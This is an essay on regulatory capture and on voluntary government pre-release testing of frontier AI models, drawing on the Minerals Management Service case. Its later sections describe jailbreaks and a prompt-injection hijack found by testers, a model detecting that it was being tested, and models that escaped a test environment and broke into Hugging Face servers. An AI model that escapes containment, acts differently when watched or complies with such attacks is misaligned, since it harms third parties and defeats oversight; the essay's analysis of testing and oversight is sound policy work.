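# Regulatory capture in AI governance and whether voluntary or limited vetting can constrain AI developers

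## What regulatory capture is, and what gives vetting its force

In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review in which the United States government examines frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability, before developers release them. Critics who agree on little else suspect that the industry has captured such oversight or soon will. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a conservative column in The Alpena News, offered as a precedent the airlines' hold over the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that once decided which carriers could fly American routes. Critics quoted by ABC News in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) fear that the government's small testing office will soften its findings out of deference to the companies. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in his Brookings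 essay *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that the industry cannot be left to regulate itself. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some of the private evaluators who test models have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI. These complaints raise the questions of how anyone would know that capture had happened and whether an examiner who depends on a company's consent can change what the company does.

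### Capture and its forms

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry repeatedly steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's. This definition follows Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, who wanted one narrow enough to test. Officials can be lenient, badly funded or wrong without being captured. Carpenter and Moss allow that the same analysis would apply to officials who serve another organised interest, such as a trade union or an activist group, but they keep to industry because it has most often been suspected of capture.

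The older literature was mainly about entry-barrier capture, in which established firms obtain rules that burden their competitors more than themselves. The Civil Aeronautics Board is the standard example. According to the column in The Alpena News, it never approved a new major airline, or "trunk carrier", in 40 years. In corrosive capture, firms weaken, delay or prevent rules or their enforcement. Carpenter and Moss think most of the plausible cases of recent decades are corrosive, and they point to federal banking agencies that ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not bind the banks they supervised.

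Distinguishing the two kinds of capture matters because repeal, the usual remedy for one, makes the other worse. Repeal may help if incumbents are using a licensing rule to shut out newcomers. But if they have already persuaded the regulator not to enforce a safety rule, repeal frees them from it entirely. AI developers could in principle attempt both kinds at once, by supporting a testing regime that small rivals cannot afford while lobbying to keep the tests shallow.

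Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new law and agency. They call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but leaves some. They suspect that weak capture is common. Weak capture is a reason to repair an agency, and in much of their book they argue against the habit of treating any sign of influence as grounds for abolition.

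### How an industry gets its way

George Stigler, the Chicago economist who gave the theory its modern form in 1971, treated regulation as something an industry acquires. The state can keep out competitors, fix prices and hold back substitute products, and in return, firms provide votes, campaign money and other support. Two of his examples were state limits on the weight of trucks and the licensing of occupations. He thought regulation generally served mainly the industry's own interests, though he allowed for exceptions.

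Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) helps explain why the public does not outbid an industry for political influence. Small groups with much at stake organise more easily than large groups with little. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million households one dollar and gives five firms 20 million dollars each. Every firm will hire a lobbyist to defend the rule, but no household will hire one to save a dollar. The political scientist James Q. Wilson called the result "client politics", which Kiesling's *What is Regulatory Capture?* treats as another name for capture. Olson's argument fits frontier AI fairly well, since a handful of developers have a great deal at stake. It fits less well where the losers are organised too, and economists after Stigler, including Sam Peltzman and Gary Becker, modelled several groups competing for the politician's favour.

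Firms can also capture an agency by getting it to withhold information. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled this in 1991 with a legislature, an agency and a regulated firm. The legislature cannot tell whether the firm's costs are low or high, but the agency sometimes finds out. A low-cost firm earns extra profit if it passes for a high-cost one, so it can offer officials a share of that profit to hide proof of its true costs. Suppose their silence is worth R to the firm, and a favour that officials value at one dollar costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, because outright bribes are illegal and substitutes such as jobs or dinners are less efficient. The firm can then offer favours worth at most R/(1 + λ) to officials. To keep officials honest, the legislature must make disclosure worth at least that much to them or write the regulation so that R is smaller. Model testing is similar, because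 an office that discovers a dangerous capability knows something that Congress and the public do not, and the developer may gain a good deal from its silence.

In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described the reverse problem, which she called information capture. American agencies must consider the material that outsiders submit on a proposed rule, and almost nothing limits how much they submit. A well-funded party can send so many technical comments, studies and objections that only other well-funded parties can follow the argument, and officials spend their time answering them. An examiner can therefore lose control if a firm sends it too little information or more than its staff can read.

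The other routes to capture work through individual officials. In the revolving door, officials come from the industry or expect to join it, and they may go easy on a future employer without anyone asking them to. Firms can also use threats. Carpenter and Moss cite models in which a regulator who would prefer to serve the public backs down for fear of a lawsuit or a political attack. James Kwak, a law professor, added cultural capture, in which officials adopt the industry's outlook through shared background, status or contact, without bribes or threats. The idea that regulators drift toward the industry's view dates back to at least 1892, when Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone. He reasoned that the older such a body grew, the more it would incline to "the business and railroad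 view of things". The letter shows only that one interested observer expected capture, as Carpenter and Moss point out, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission.

### What would prove it

Carpenter and Moss ask three things of anyone who alleges capture.

1. State what the public interest required, in terms definite enough that someone could show them to be wrong. One scholar might use the repeated choices of elected majorities; another might use a calculation of costs and benefits. Either will do, so long as the claim can fail.
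2. Show that policy moved away from that standard and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about, and that its action was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Most people who allege capture show only that the industry had a motive or that it gained, and they omit the third step. Stigler encouraged this shortcut, since he held that a law's true purpose should be deduced from its effects. The problem, as the economist Roger Noll recognized, is that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone looking for winners will always find them.

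For the same reason, industry support for a rule does not prove capture. W. Kip Viscusi, another economist, observed in 1992 that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to a federal limit on cotton dust once they complied with it, and he inferred that they now valued the limit as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but Carpenter and Moss reply that rules also survive because of inertia, the many obstacles to passing any American law, or public support. A company may support a rule because it has already paid to comply, because it wants customers to trust the product, or because it believes the rule is right, and in each case the rule may serve the public. Carpenter also showed, in a 2004 mathematical model, that a regulator with no bias towards industry can still favour some established firms, because it learns about firms from experience and knows those firms best. Similarly,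 an office that has tested five of a developer's models will probably clear the sixth faster than it would clear the first model from a developer it has never dealt with.

AI policy already offers cases that call for this restraint. ABC News reported that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the federal testing office more money and support. That request is consistent with wanting a friendly examiner whose costs fall on smaller rivals, but also with believing that an office with 10 million dollars a year is too small for its job. Commentators are similarly divided over the companies' wider readiness to accept common rules. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), in The Patriot Post, accused AI firms of wanting antitrust law out of the way so that they could form a cartel. A few weeks later, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the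 libertarian Cato Institute, judged the September accord, a non-binding pledge that six companies made at the White House, to be in many ways a positive step. Choosing between such readings requires evidence of how the rules affect competitors and safety, and of what the companies did to get them.

The review *Regulatory Capture Recaptured* describes the standard as demanding. Even the Civil Aeronautics Board does not clearly meet it. Carpenter and Moss call the Board the American case that probably comes closest, but still find the industry's own part hard to prove. They accept that they will miss some real capture, and consider this a reasonable trade-off while false diagnoses are so much more common. The trade-off looks worse where an arrangement is private, because the third step depends on documents, testimony and a visible record of decisions, and a confidential voluntary review produces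 little of this evidence. A lack of proof that such a review is captured is therefore only weak evidence that it is not.

### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), a bureau of the US Interior Department with about 1,600 employees, leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated drilling safety. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and began a spill of about 4.9 million barrels. Within a month, the Interior Secretary announced that he would break up MMS. In *Captured by Disaster?*, Carrigan (2014) doubted that the agency had been captured, though he wrote that at first glance it presents "perhaps the clearest case of capture in recent history".

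The case for capture begins with a 2008 report by the department's inspector general on a programme whose staff collected the government's royalties in oil and gas and then sold the fuel. Nine of the nineteen employees accused had accepted meals, trips, parties and golf from the industry between 2002 and 2006, and two had sexual relationships with industry contacts. Senior officials had steered consulting contracts to newly retired colleagues.

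A second investigation, *Island Operating Company, et al* (Interior Department Office of Inspector General, 2010), examined the MMS district office at Lake Charles, Louisiana, whose inspectors checked offshore platforms. Investigators found that taking gifts from oil and gas companies had been common there. Two inspectors had flown on a private plane to a college football game as guests of a manager at a production company. Another carried out four inspections of platforms run by the Island Operating Company while negotiating a job with it, which he later took. One inspector told an acquaintance in the industry by e-mail that he accepted gifts only from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway", but when investigators asked, he denied ever trading a gift for leniency. The district manager explained, "Obviously, we're all oil industry." Most of his inspectors had worked on the same platforms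 and grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected.

Few official inquiries have described the revolving door and cultural capture more vividly than this. There is also evidence that safety suffered somewhere in the agency. *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (Denver Post, 2010) reported that a consultant had warned MMS six years earlier that the device meant to stop blowouts might fail in deep water, and that the agency had required no changes.

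Carrigan (2012) countered in *Structured to Fail?* that most of the misconduct, including the worst, took place in the revenue division, which worked from Colorado and had little to do with the people regulating rigs from Louisiana. In a 2008 memorandum, the inspector general had written of "a relatively small group of individuals" (quoted by JURIST in *US Secretary of the Interior promises swift response to corruption report*, 2008). Lake Charles was one of five district offices in the Gulf region, and gifts there fell sharply after January 2007, when MMS dismissed a regional supervisor for accepting a gift. None of the gifts on record secured the deepwater drilling rules in force in 2010.

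Carrigan was nearly as sceptical of the rival explanation, which the Interior Secretary acted on, that an agency which earns money from drilling will not police it. The government had created MMS in 1982 because its predecessor, a scientific survey, was neglecting revenue, and it put revenue collection and regulation in separate divisions so that neither would dominate the other. Auditors and congressional committees complained about revenue collection for most of the agency's life, which would be surprising if revenue had been crowding out safety. Congress did let MMS keep part of the rent on offshore leases, as critics noted, but it fixed the sum in advance. Companies also paid that rent only on tracts that were not yet producing, so a regulator protecting its budget would have had a reason to refuse permission to drill. *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), published in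 The Regulatory Review, summarised a seminar at which Carrigan suggested that, if anything, regulation had got in the way of revenue collection.

Carrigan did not entirely clear the agency's design. He found that federal agencies that combine regulation with other work do perform worse on average, and MMS housed leasing and safety regulation in one division, where their aims could clash directly. But in his account, outside pressure decided the clash. From 1995 Congress passed a series of laws to encourage offshore exploration or raise more revenue from it, starting with one that waived royalties on new deepwater leases. Presidents of both parties opened more of the seabed. In *Reform in Real Time*, a later chapter, Carrigan counted 22 congressional hearings with substantial discussion of offshore regulation between 1982 and 1995, but only one that touched on regulation in any serious way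 between 1996 and 2009. Public opinion moved in the same direction. In April 1990 Americans told Gallup, by nearly four to one, that they would put environmental protection before economic growth; by early 2010 growth led by 15 points.

Whether MMS passes the first step depends on how the public interest is defined. The agency largely served it if it means what elected majorities repeatedly chose, but fell badly short if it means a sum of costs and benefits that includes 11 deaths and the largest offshore spill in American history. The evidence on the second step is mixed. Oil spills had been low for decades, at roughly 121,000 barrels in the 35 years to 2009 against more than 430,000 in the ten years before that, but Carrigan warns that such a record is weak evidence about rare disasters. The third step fails for the drilling rules, at least on what investigators found. The companies acted,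 and their gifts may well have won them some leniency at Lake Charles, but nobody has shown that the gifts influenced the rules.

Carrigan's argument still has a gap. Congress and the White House wanted more drilling, but the oil industry wanted it too and said so, and may have influenced them. Carpenter and Moss count capture of legislation as capture. Anyone alleging it here would have to show how far the industry's lobbying produced the laws of 1995 to 2006, and how far voters who disliked expensive petrol would have got them anyway. The same problem arises whenever an administration tells its AI examiners to be lenient, because the leniency looks the same whether officials are following the companies, the voters or a president's own convictions.

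### The powers an examiner may hold

MMS had the authority to send inspectors onto platforms to write up violations, to fine operators, and to withhold drilling permits. Few bodies that examine AI models have comparable powers. The table lists the powers a vetting body may hold, from weakest to strongest, and what each leaves under the developer's control.

| Power | What the examiner may do | What the developer still decides |
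|---|---|---|
| Notice | Learn before release that a model is coming | Everything about the model and its release |
| Access | Use the model, or see records and speak to staff | Which version to show, for how long, with which safeguards switched on |
| Testing | Run its own trials and give the developer the results | Whether to act on the results |
| Publication | Tell the public what the trials found | Whether to release in spite of them |
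| Delay | Hold back a release for a fixed time | Whether to change anything before the time runs out |
| Conditions | Insist on safeguards or limits on use | Whether to release on those terms |
| Refusal | Forbid the release | Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company, unless the ban covers it |
| Recall | Order a released model withdrawn | Little, though nobody can call back copies that users have downloaded |

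This order reflects formal strength, which does not always match practical effect. Publication can hurt a developer more than a week's delay. The US road safety agency, for example, crash-tests cars and publishes the results, and a poor result hurts sales even if no one bans the car. An examiner that stops publishing therefore gives up one of the few powers it can use without a developer's cooperation. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the federal AI testing office, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had stopped publishing.

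Earlier powers also limit later ones. A body that can refuse a release but sees only a summary written by the developer will either base its refusals on the developer's evidence or hardly ever refuse. A developer can grant any power in the table by agreement, including by promising not to release without approval. The difference between a voluntary arrangement and a legal one matters when the developer changes its mind, because only the legal one still binds it.

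### What a voluntary examiner can obtain

Whether a developer agrees to an examiner's request depends on the cost of refusal, meaning what the developer would lose by declining. Suppose, using invented figures, that each day of delay costs a developer $10 million in lost sales and lost ground to rivals, and that refusing the examiner would cost it $200 million in total. The developer will wait only as long as waiting is cheaper than refusing. Twenty days of delay cost $200 million, so an examiner with no legal power can obtain at most 20 days. If its tests need 30, it will not finish them.

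In general the limit is C/d days, where C is the cost of refusal and d is the cost of a day's delay. The cost of any changes the examiner requests to the model also counts against C. If the examiner also wants a safeguard that would cost the developer 120 million, only eight days are left. The examiner may get much less than the limit, because the developer knows both figures better and has reason to exaggerate what a day costs. This is again Laffont and Tirole's problem, in which the firm has the private information.

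A cost of 200 million dollars usually comes from the chance of a larger loss, rather than a certain one. For example, a 10 per cent chance of losing a government contract worth 2 billion dollars has an expected cost of 200 million. If the company comes to think the chance is only 2 per cent, the expected cost falls to 40 million and the examiner's 20 days fall to four. Capture can therefore weaken a voluntary review without changing its terms, because the industry can persuade the officials who award contracts, or who might propose a stricter law, to let a refusal go unpunished.

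Several things make it riskier for a developer to refuse vetting. A developer that sells to the government has more to lose. A refusal that becomes public may frighten customers and investors, and if the model later does harm, lawyers for the injured will ask why the company turned the examiners away. Fear of legislation also discourages refusal, as long as legislators look able to pass it. The strongest deterrent is probably an example of the government acting against a developer. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recalled that two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. After that, a developer considering a refusal had to allow for the possibility that officials might use some power outside the voluntary procedure.

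Secrecy makes it easier for a company to refuse vetting, because a refusal that nobody hears of cannot harm its reputation. In September 2026, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration had not released the voluntary testing framework it had finalised the month before. Outsiders who do not know what companies were asked to do can hardly notice when one declines. A government that has staked its prestige on the companies' speed also has trouble making credible threats.

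How much a developer loses from each day of delay also varies. The loss rises when a rival is about to release a comparable model, and falls if all the leading developers accept the same wait or if the developer can use the model internally in the meantime. Internal use makes the developer more willing to wait, but an examination that covers only public release doesn't address the risks of that use.

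The same arithmetic applies to a statute. If the only penalty for releasing an unapproved model were a fine of 50 million dollars, the law in this example would secure only five days of delay, fewer than the voluntary arrangement did. A court order that stops the release has more force because it puts the entire value of the release at stake. The force of vetting therefore depends on more than whether it is voluntary or compulsory. Four questions help to assess it, and they apply to any examiner in any industry.

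MMS inspectors could go aboard the platforms to see them, though the Gulf held about 4,000. The agency could also refuse a permit to drill, a stronger power than most AI examiners have over a model. Congress paid for MMS, partly out of rents from the companies, and the inspectors' next employer was often one of the firms they inspected. MMS looks weakest on how much a refusal cost the firm. From 2004 to 2009, according to the inspector general, the platform owners who used the Island Operating Company paid a total of $572,500 in fines. In the same period, MMS twice gave the company its district safety award, which firms used in their advertising.

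## Government testing of AI models by agreement

No statute requires developers to show unreleased models to the American or British government. The two governments' testing offices, CAISI and UK AISI, test these models under agreements that developers can decline to sign. Taxpayers fund both offices, so neither needs developers' money, but they can't test unreleased models without developers' consent.

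### How the institutes gained access

In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House that independent experts would help test their models before release. That November, at a British government summit at Bletchley Park, leading developers agreed that governments could test the models too, and Britain and the United States each announced an institute to do so. Neither agreement set a deadline or a penalty. The following April, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the British institute anything close to pre-release access. The others received some bad press but faced few other consequences.

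Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first formal agreements with the American institute in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements covered major new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1. They tested the models' skill in biology, hacking and software development, and published the results.

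Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became CAISI in June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* mentions this role. It was published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI. CAISI therefore both examines the developers and manages the government's relations with them. It is not a regulator, but the two jobs can conflict, as leasing and safety regulation could at MMS.

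In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Each agreement can therefore change with the administration in power as well as with the developer's wishes.

The office has had trouble keeping a director. According to ABC News, the administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By late October the office had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the office's staff had recently begun reporting informally to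 a White House office. Some observers thought this might bring the testers more influence and money. Their budget is about one-eighth of UK AISI's.

### What happens in a test

The developer and the testers first agree on what access the testers will have. The simplest option is the interface that customers use, but the developer's safeguards are still switched on there. If the model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the testers cannot tell whether it could have done so. To find out what a criminal could get from the model after defeating the safeguards, they need a version without them. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had given UK AISI such versions, along with prototypes of new safeguards and the written reasoning of the system that monitors users for misuse. Without such material, testers would spend much of their time guessing where a defence is likely to be weak.

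The 2026 agreements also let CAISI test models in classified environments, as Nextgov reported in *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Government specialists can then ask questions that would themselves reveal secrets about weapons or hacking.

Testers usually combine several methods. They ask the model sets of questions and score the answers. They give it longer tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and see how far it gets. They also attack its safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it should refuse.

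At least the outline of one of CAISI's question sets is public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the office. Most older tests ask for something plainly harmful, but DualChem uses realistic questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or a poisoner. It aims to measure "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly; the best answered about 67 per cent. The models often identified a question as open to misuse and answered it anyway, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

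Scale and CAISI keep the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. According to Scale's head of policy, the government chose the subject, but Scale, a private company that also works for AI developers, built the test. Meta, itself a developer, bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025. Nothing suggests that this affected DualChem, but a small office that relies on industry for its tests is less able to notice if one of them is too lenient.

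When the testing ends, the examiner reports to the developer. Confidentiality terms protect the developer's trade secrets, and whether the findings are published depends on the agreement and on the examiner's superiors. The institutes published their joint tests in 2024. In September 2025, CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. CAISI needed nobody's permission because anyone could download the models. The reports on American models stopped in 2026. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, The Wall Street Journal reported in June that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out Executive Order 14409. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

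A bad test result has no fixed consequence. The developer may fix the flaw, add a safeguard, postpone the release or go ahead with it, and the agreement gives CAISI no power to block the release. Officials who are alarmed enough can look for authority in other laws, as they did in June 2026 when they used export controls against two Anthropic models.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order sets up a second route to testing alongside CAISI's agreements and puts different people in charge of that route.

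The review applies to a "covered frontier model", which the order does not define. Agencies must instead develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, decides which models exceed it, after consulting the National Cyber Director and others. Because hacking is the only capability that counts, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would fall outside the review.

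The Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) lead the work. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models but would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

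Under the voluntary framework that the agencies had 60 days to design, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered one;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who receive the model early so that they can use it to protect important computer systems.

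Under the order's wording, the 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, which is earlier than the public release that news reports often give as the endpoint. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would be within the terms.

Under section 3(c), these provisions cannot be read to authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The order gives the government no power to hold back a release, demand a safeguard or publish a result. In the range of powers from notice to recall, the framework goes no further than testing. However, the exclusion applies only to the order's section on frontier models and does not affect any power that agencies already hold under other laws. Lawyers writing in Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* concluded that taking part might be close to mandatory in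 practice, because a company that declined would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, went further and called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

Trump was due to sign a stronger, broader draft of the order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, wrote that Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology industry leaders. The length of the review was among his concerns, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. The lawyers in Mondaq put the review period in the earlier draft at 90 days.

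This looks like corrosive capture, and unlike most allegations, it includes a report that the industry acted just before the policy changed in its favour. But that is still only a report, nobody has published what the callers asked for, and Trump had favoured light regulation of AI long before they called. The allegation also lacks a public-interest standard. To show that the change harmed the public, a critic would have to say how long a proper test takes and show that 30 days is too short. That may well be true of some tests, but outsiders can't easily argue either way because the benchmarks are classified.

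### The unpublished framework

On 3 August 2026 a White House official announced that the framework was complete but gave no details of how the government would measure models or report results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. The official also said that the government would not "broadcast" documents to everyone merely because they were unclassified (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

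The next day, officials briefed companies on the finished text. These included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Nvidia staff also joined the meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Nvidia makes the chips that most models run on and champions models that anyone can download. Companies that weren't invited did not learn what the framework contained.

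Consulting the examined firms is normal and often sensible, since they know things about their models that officials do not. But the usual American rulemaking procedure also lets everyone else read the proposal, object to it and see who else commented. Wagner complained that well-funded parties overwhelm that procedure. Here, as far as is known, only the industry had a chance to comment, and a smaller developer could not check whether the terms favoured its larger rivals.

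Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that litigates over executive power, requested the documents from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) describes the framework and the measures around it as a secret regulatory regime, and points out that the government has named no statute as its basis. The complaint is one side's pleading, but the second point is easy to check, and the government could have answered it by naming a statute. On 10 September CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished. Days later the government handed over 132 pages, which told the group very little. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed.

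The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused that too, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The office sent a list of the records it was withholding. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an account of the letter on the small website Bot Mutiny, goes through the list. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly on national security grounds, under an exemption meant for classified records, although the official in August had described it as unclassified. The only record the government linked to the programme's legal authority was a 24 May draft of the executive order. The framework was still secret in early November, and there has been no sign of its release since.

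Of the 30 records on the list, 28 are messages sent to AI developers between 25 June and 17 September, naming the trusted partners that the government had cleared to use a covered model early. The government explained that it had drawn these partners from confidential customer lists. Officials were therefore deciding which of a developer's customers could have a new model first, and they had started five weeks before the framework was finished. This gave them more influence over the companies than "voluntary testing" suggests, but it was influence over who gets a model, which is little evidence of whether anyone made the model safer. It also gives developers a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the office that clears their customers.

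### What the tests have changed

Most of the public evidence that government testing works dates from 2025 and comes from the developers. The best American example concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser and other software on a user's behalf. OpenAI gave CAISI early access in July 2025, which let the testers learn how the system was built, and they attacked it after its release. They found two security flaws, which OpenAI's engineers at first believed were harmless because of other defences. The testers then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent through text it reads. The combined attack succeeded about half the time and would have let a stranger control the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

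In the same year, UK AISI spent months attacking the safeguards OpenAI uses to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. It sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed some of its software and retrained some of its filters in response. Anthropic gave both institutes successive versions of the filters that guard its Claude models, including some not yet deployed. In one case the testers found a jailbreak that worked on nearly any forbidden request, and Anthropic rebuilt part of the system because a patch would not have been enough.

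Anthropic and OpenAI published these accounts themselves, in posts that also advertised how well they cooperate with governments. The findings are credible because the companies had little reason to invent embarrassing faults in their own products. But they chose which findings to describe, and readers cannot tell how many others they left out. Neither company described postponing a release or withholding a capability because of a government test. Most of the changes they did describe were ones a company would want anyway, since no developer benefits when strangers can hijack its customers' accounts. By the C/d calculation, an examiner with little leverage can obtain such repairs because they cost the developer so little. The published cases do not show what would happen if a repair cost the developer a month of sales.

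In at least one case, a poor result had no visible effect. During the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, American testers using publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards most of the time. Anthropic released the model in October, and the institutes published this finding in November. Anthropic alone had decided that the model was not capable enough to need stronger protection, though that view was defensible.

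Since June 2026, outsiders have had almost no evidence for judging the testing. CAISI has stopped publishing, and the government has released no results from the new framework. Outsiders cannot tell whether testers have persuaded a developer to delay a dangerous model or have found serious faults that a developer ignored. Secrecy also makes it easier for developers to ignore findings or refuse tests.

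### What the tests can miss

Time limits what any tester can find. If a model never misbehaves in n trials, a statistical rule of thumb gives 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, that limit is one in a hundred. If customers then make a million similar requests a day, the model could still fail up to 10,000 times a day. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 would take some 300,000 trials, and many of the most important tests involve long tasks or human experts, so testers cannot repeat them that often. A single successful attack on a model's safeguards proves a weakness, but finding one takes skilled people and time. Failure to find one within 30 days is weak evidence that an attacker with a year would also fail.

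The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was also giving some testers only days to examine its models, when it had once allowed months, and that some examined an earlier version than the one it released. OpenAI said the versions were practically identical. But even a small change after testing can matter, and developers keep changing models after release by retraining them or connecting them to new tools. CIO Dive reported that CAISI's agreements also cover assessment after deployment, but an office of CAISI's size probably cannot keep up with updates from five developers.

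Some models can also detect when they are being tested. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that about 13 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's transcripts from one automated audit included remarks about being tested. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of suspicion, it behaved worse in some cases. Good conduct in a test may therefore be partly a response to the test itself, and the better models get at detecting tests, the less a good result shows about how they behave elsewhere. This affects measures of what a model can do less than measures of what it tends to do, provided that the model performs as well as it can.

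The main criticism of the 2026 framework is that it is too narrow. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* says that, from what has leaked, the framework seems to omit many of the central concerns about AI safety. CAISI's own agreements are broader, as its work on chemistry shows. But Gizmodo described a struggle inside the White House over who should review models, and the order gives the leading role to agencies that specialise in hacking and defending against it.

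The largest gap is internal deployment. Developers use their newest models inside the company, to write software and do research, before offering them to anyone else. Under the order, the government gets access to a model at most 30 days before the trusted partners receive it, and officials have no right to see it earlier or to know how the company is using it. A model can do damage without being released. In July 2026, models in internal testing at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review scheduled around a release date may not have begun when something like this happens. If a developer keeps its best model for its own research and never releases it, no review is required.

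Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, argued after the summer's incidents that companies' voluntary reports had proved insufficient. Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, power to investigate serious incidents, and more visibility into internal deployment. Developers can reasonably answer that their internal systems hold their most valuable secrets, and that every outsider with access gives rivals and foreign spies another way in. Those risks justify careful terms of access, but they are a weaker argument against all inspection because the companies already invite outside researchers in when it suits them. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI let two independent groups study about 1,300 transcripts of what its agents had done.

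### The case for agreement, and how to strengthen it

Defenders of voluntary testing argue that it builds knowledge a law would need anyway. Nobody in 2023 knew how to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and a statute written then would have required methods that were out of date within a year. Fall said in May 2026 that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding frontier AI, and that working with developers helped CAISI do more of it. The American institute had its first agreements nine months after the government announced its creation, which is faster than Congress usually passes a law. Developers have also shown testers material that a legislature might not have thought to require, such as prototypes of safeguards. They may be more willing to share such material when the tester cannot use it to punish them.

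The agreements have outlasted a compulsory reporting requirement. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, while the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI survived in revised form. Compulsory schemes are therefore not always more durable than voluntary ones, although Biden's requirement rested on an executive order, which a successor could revoke more easily than a statute.

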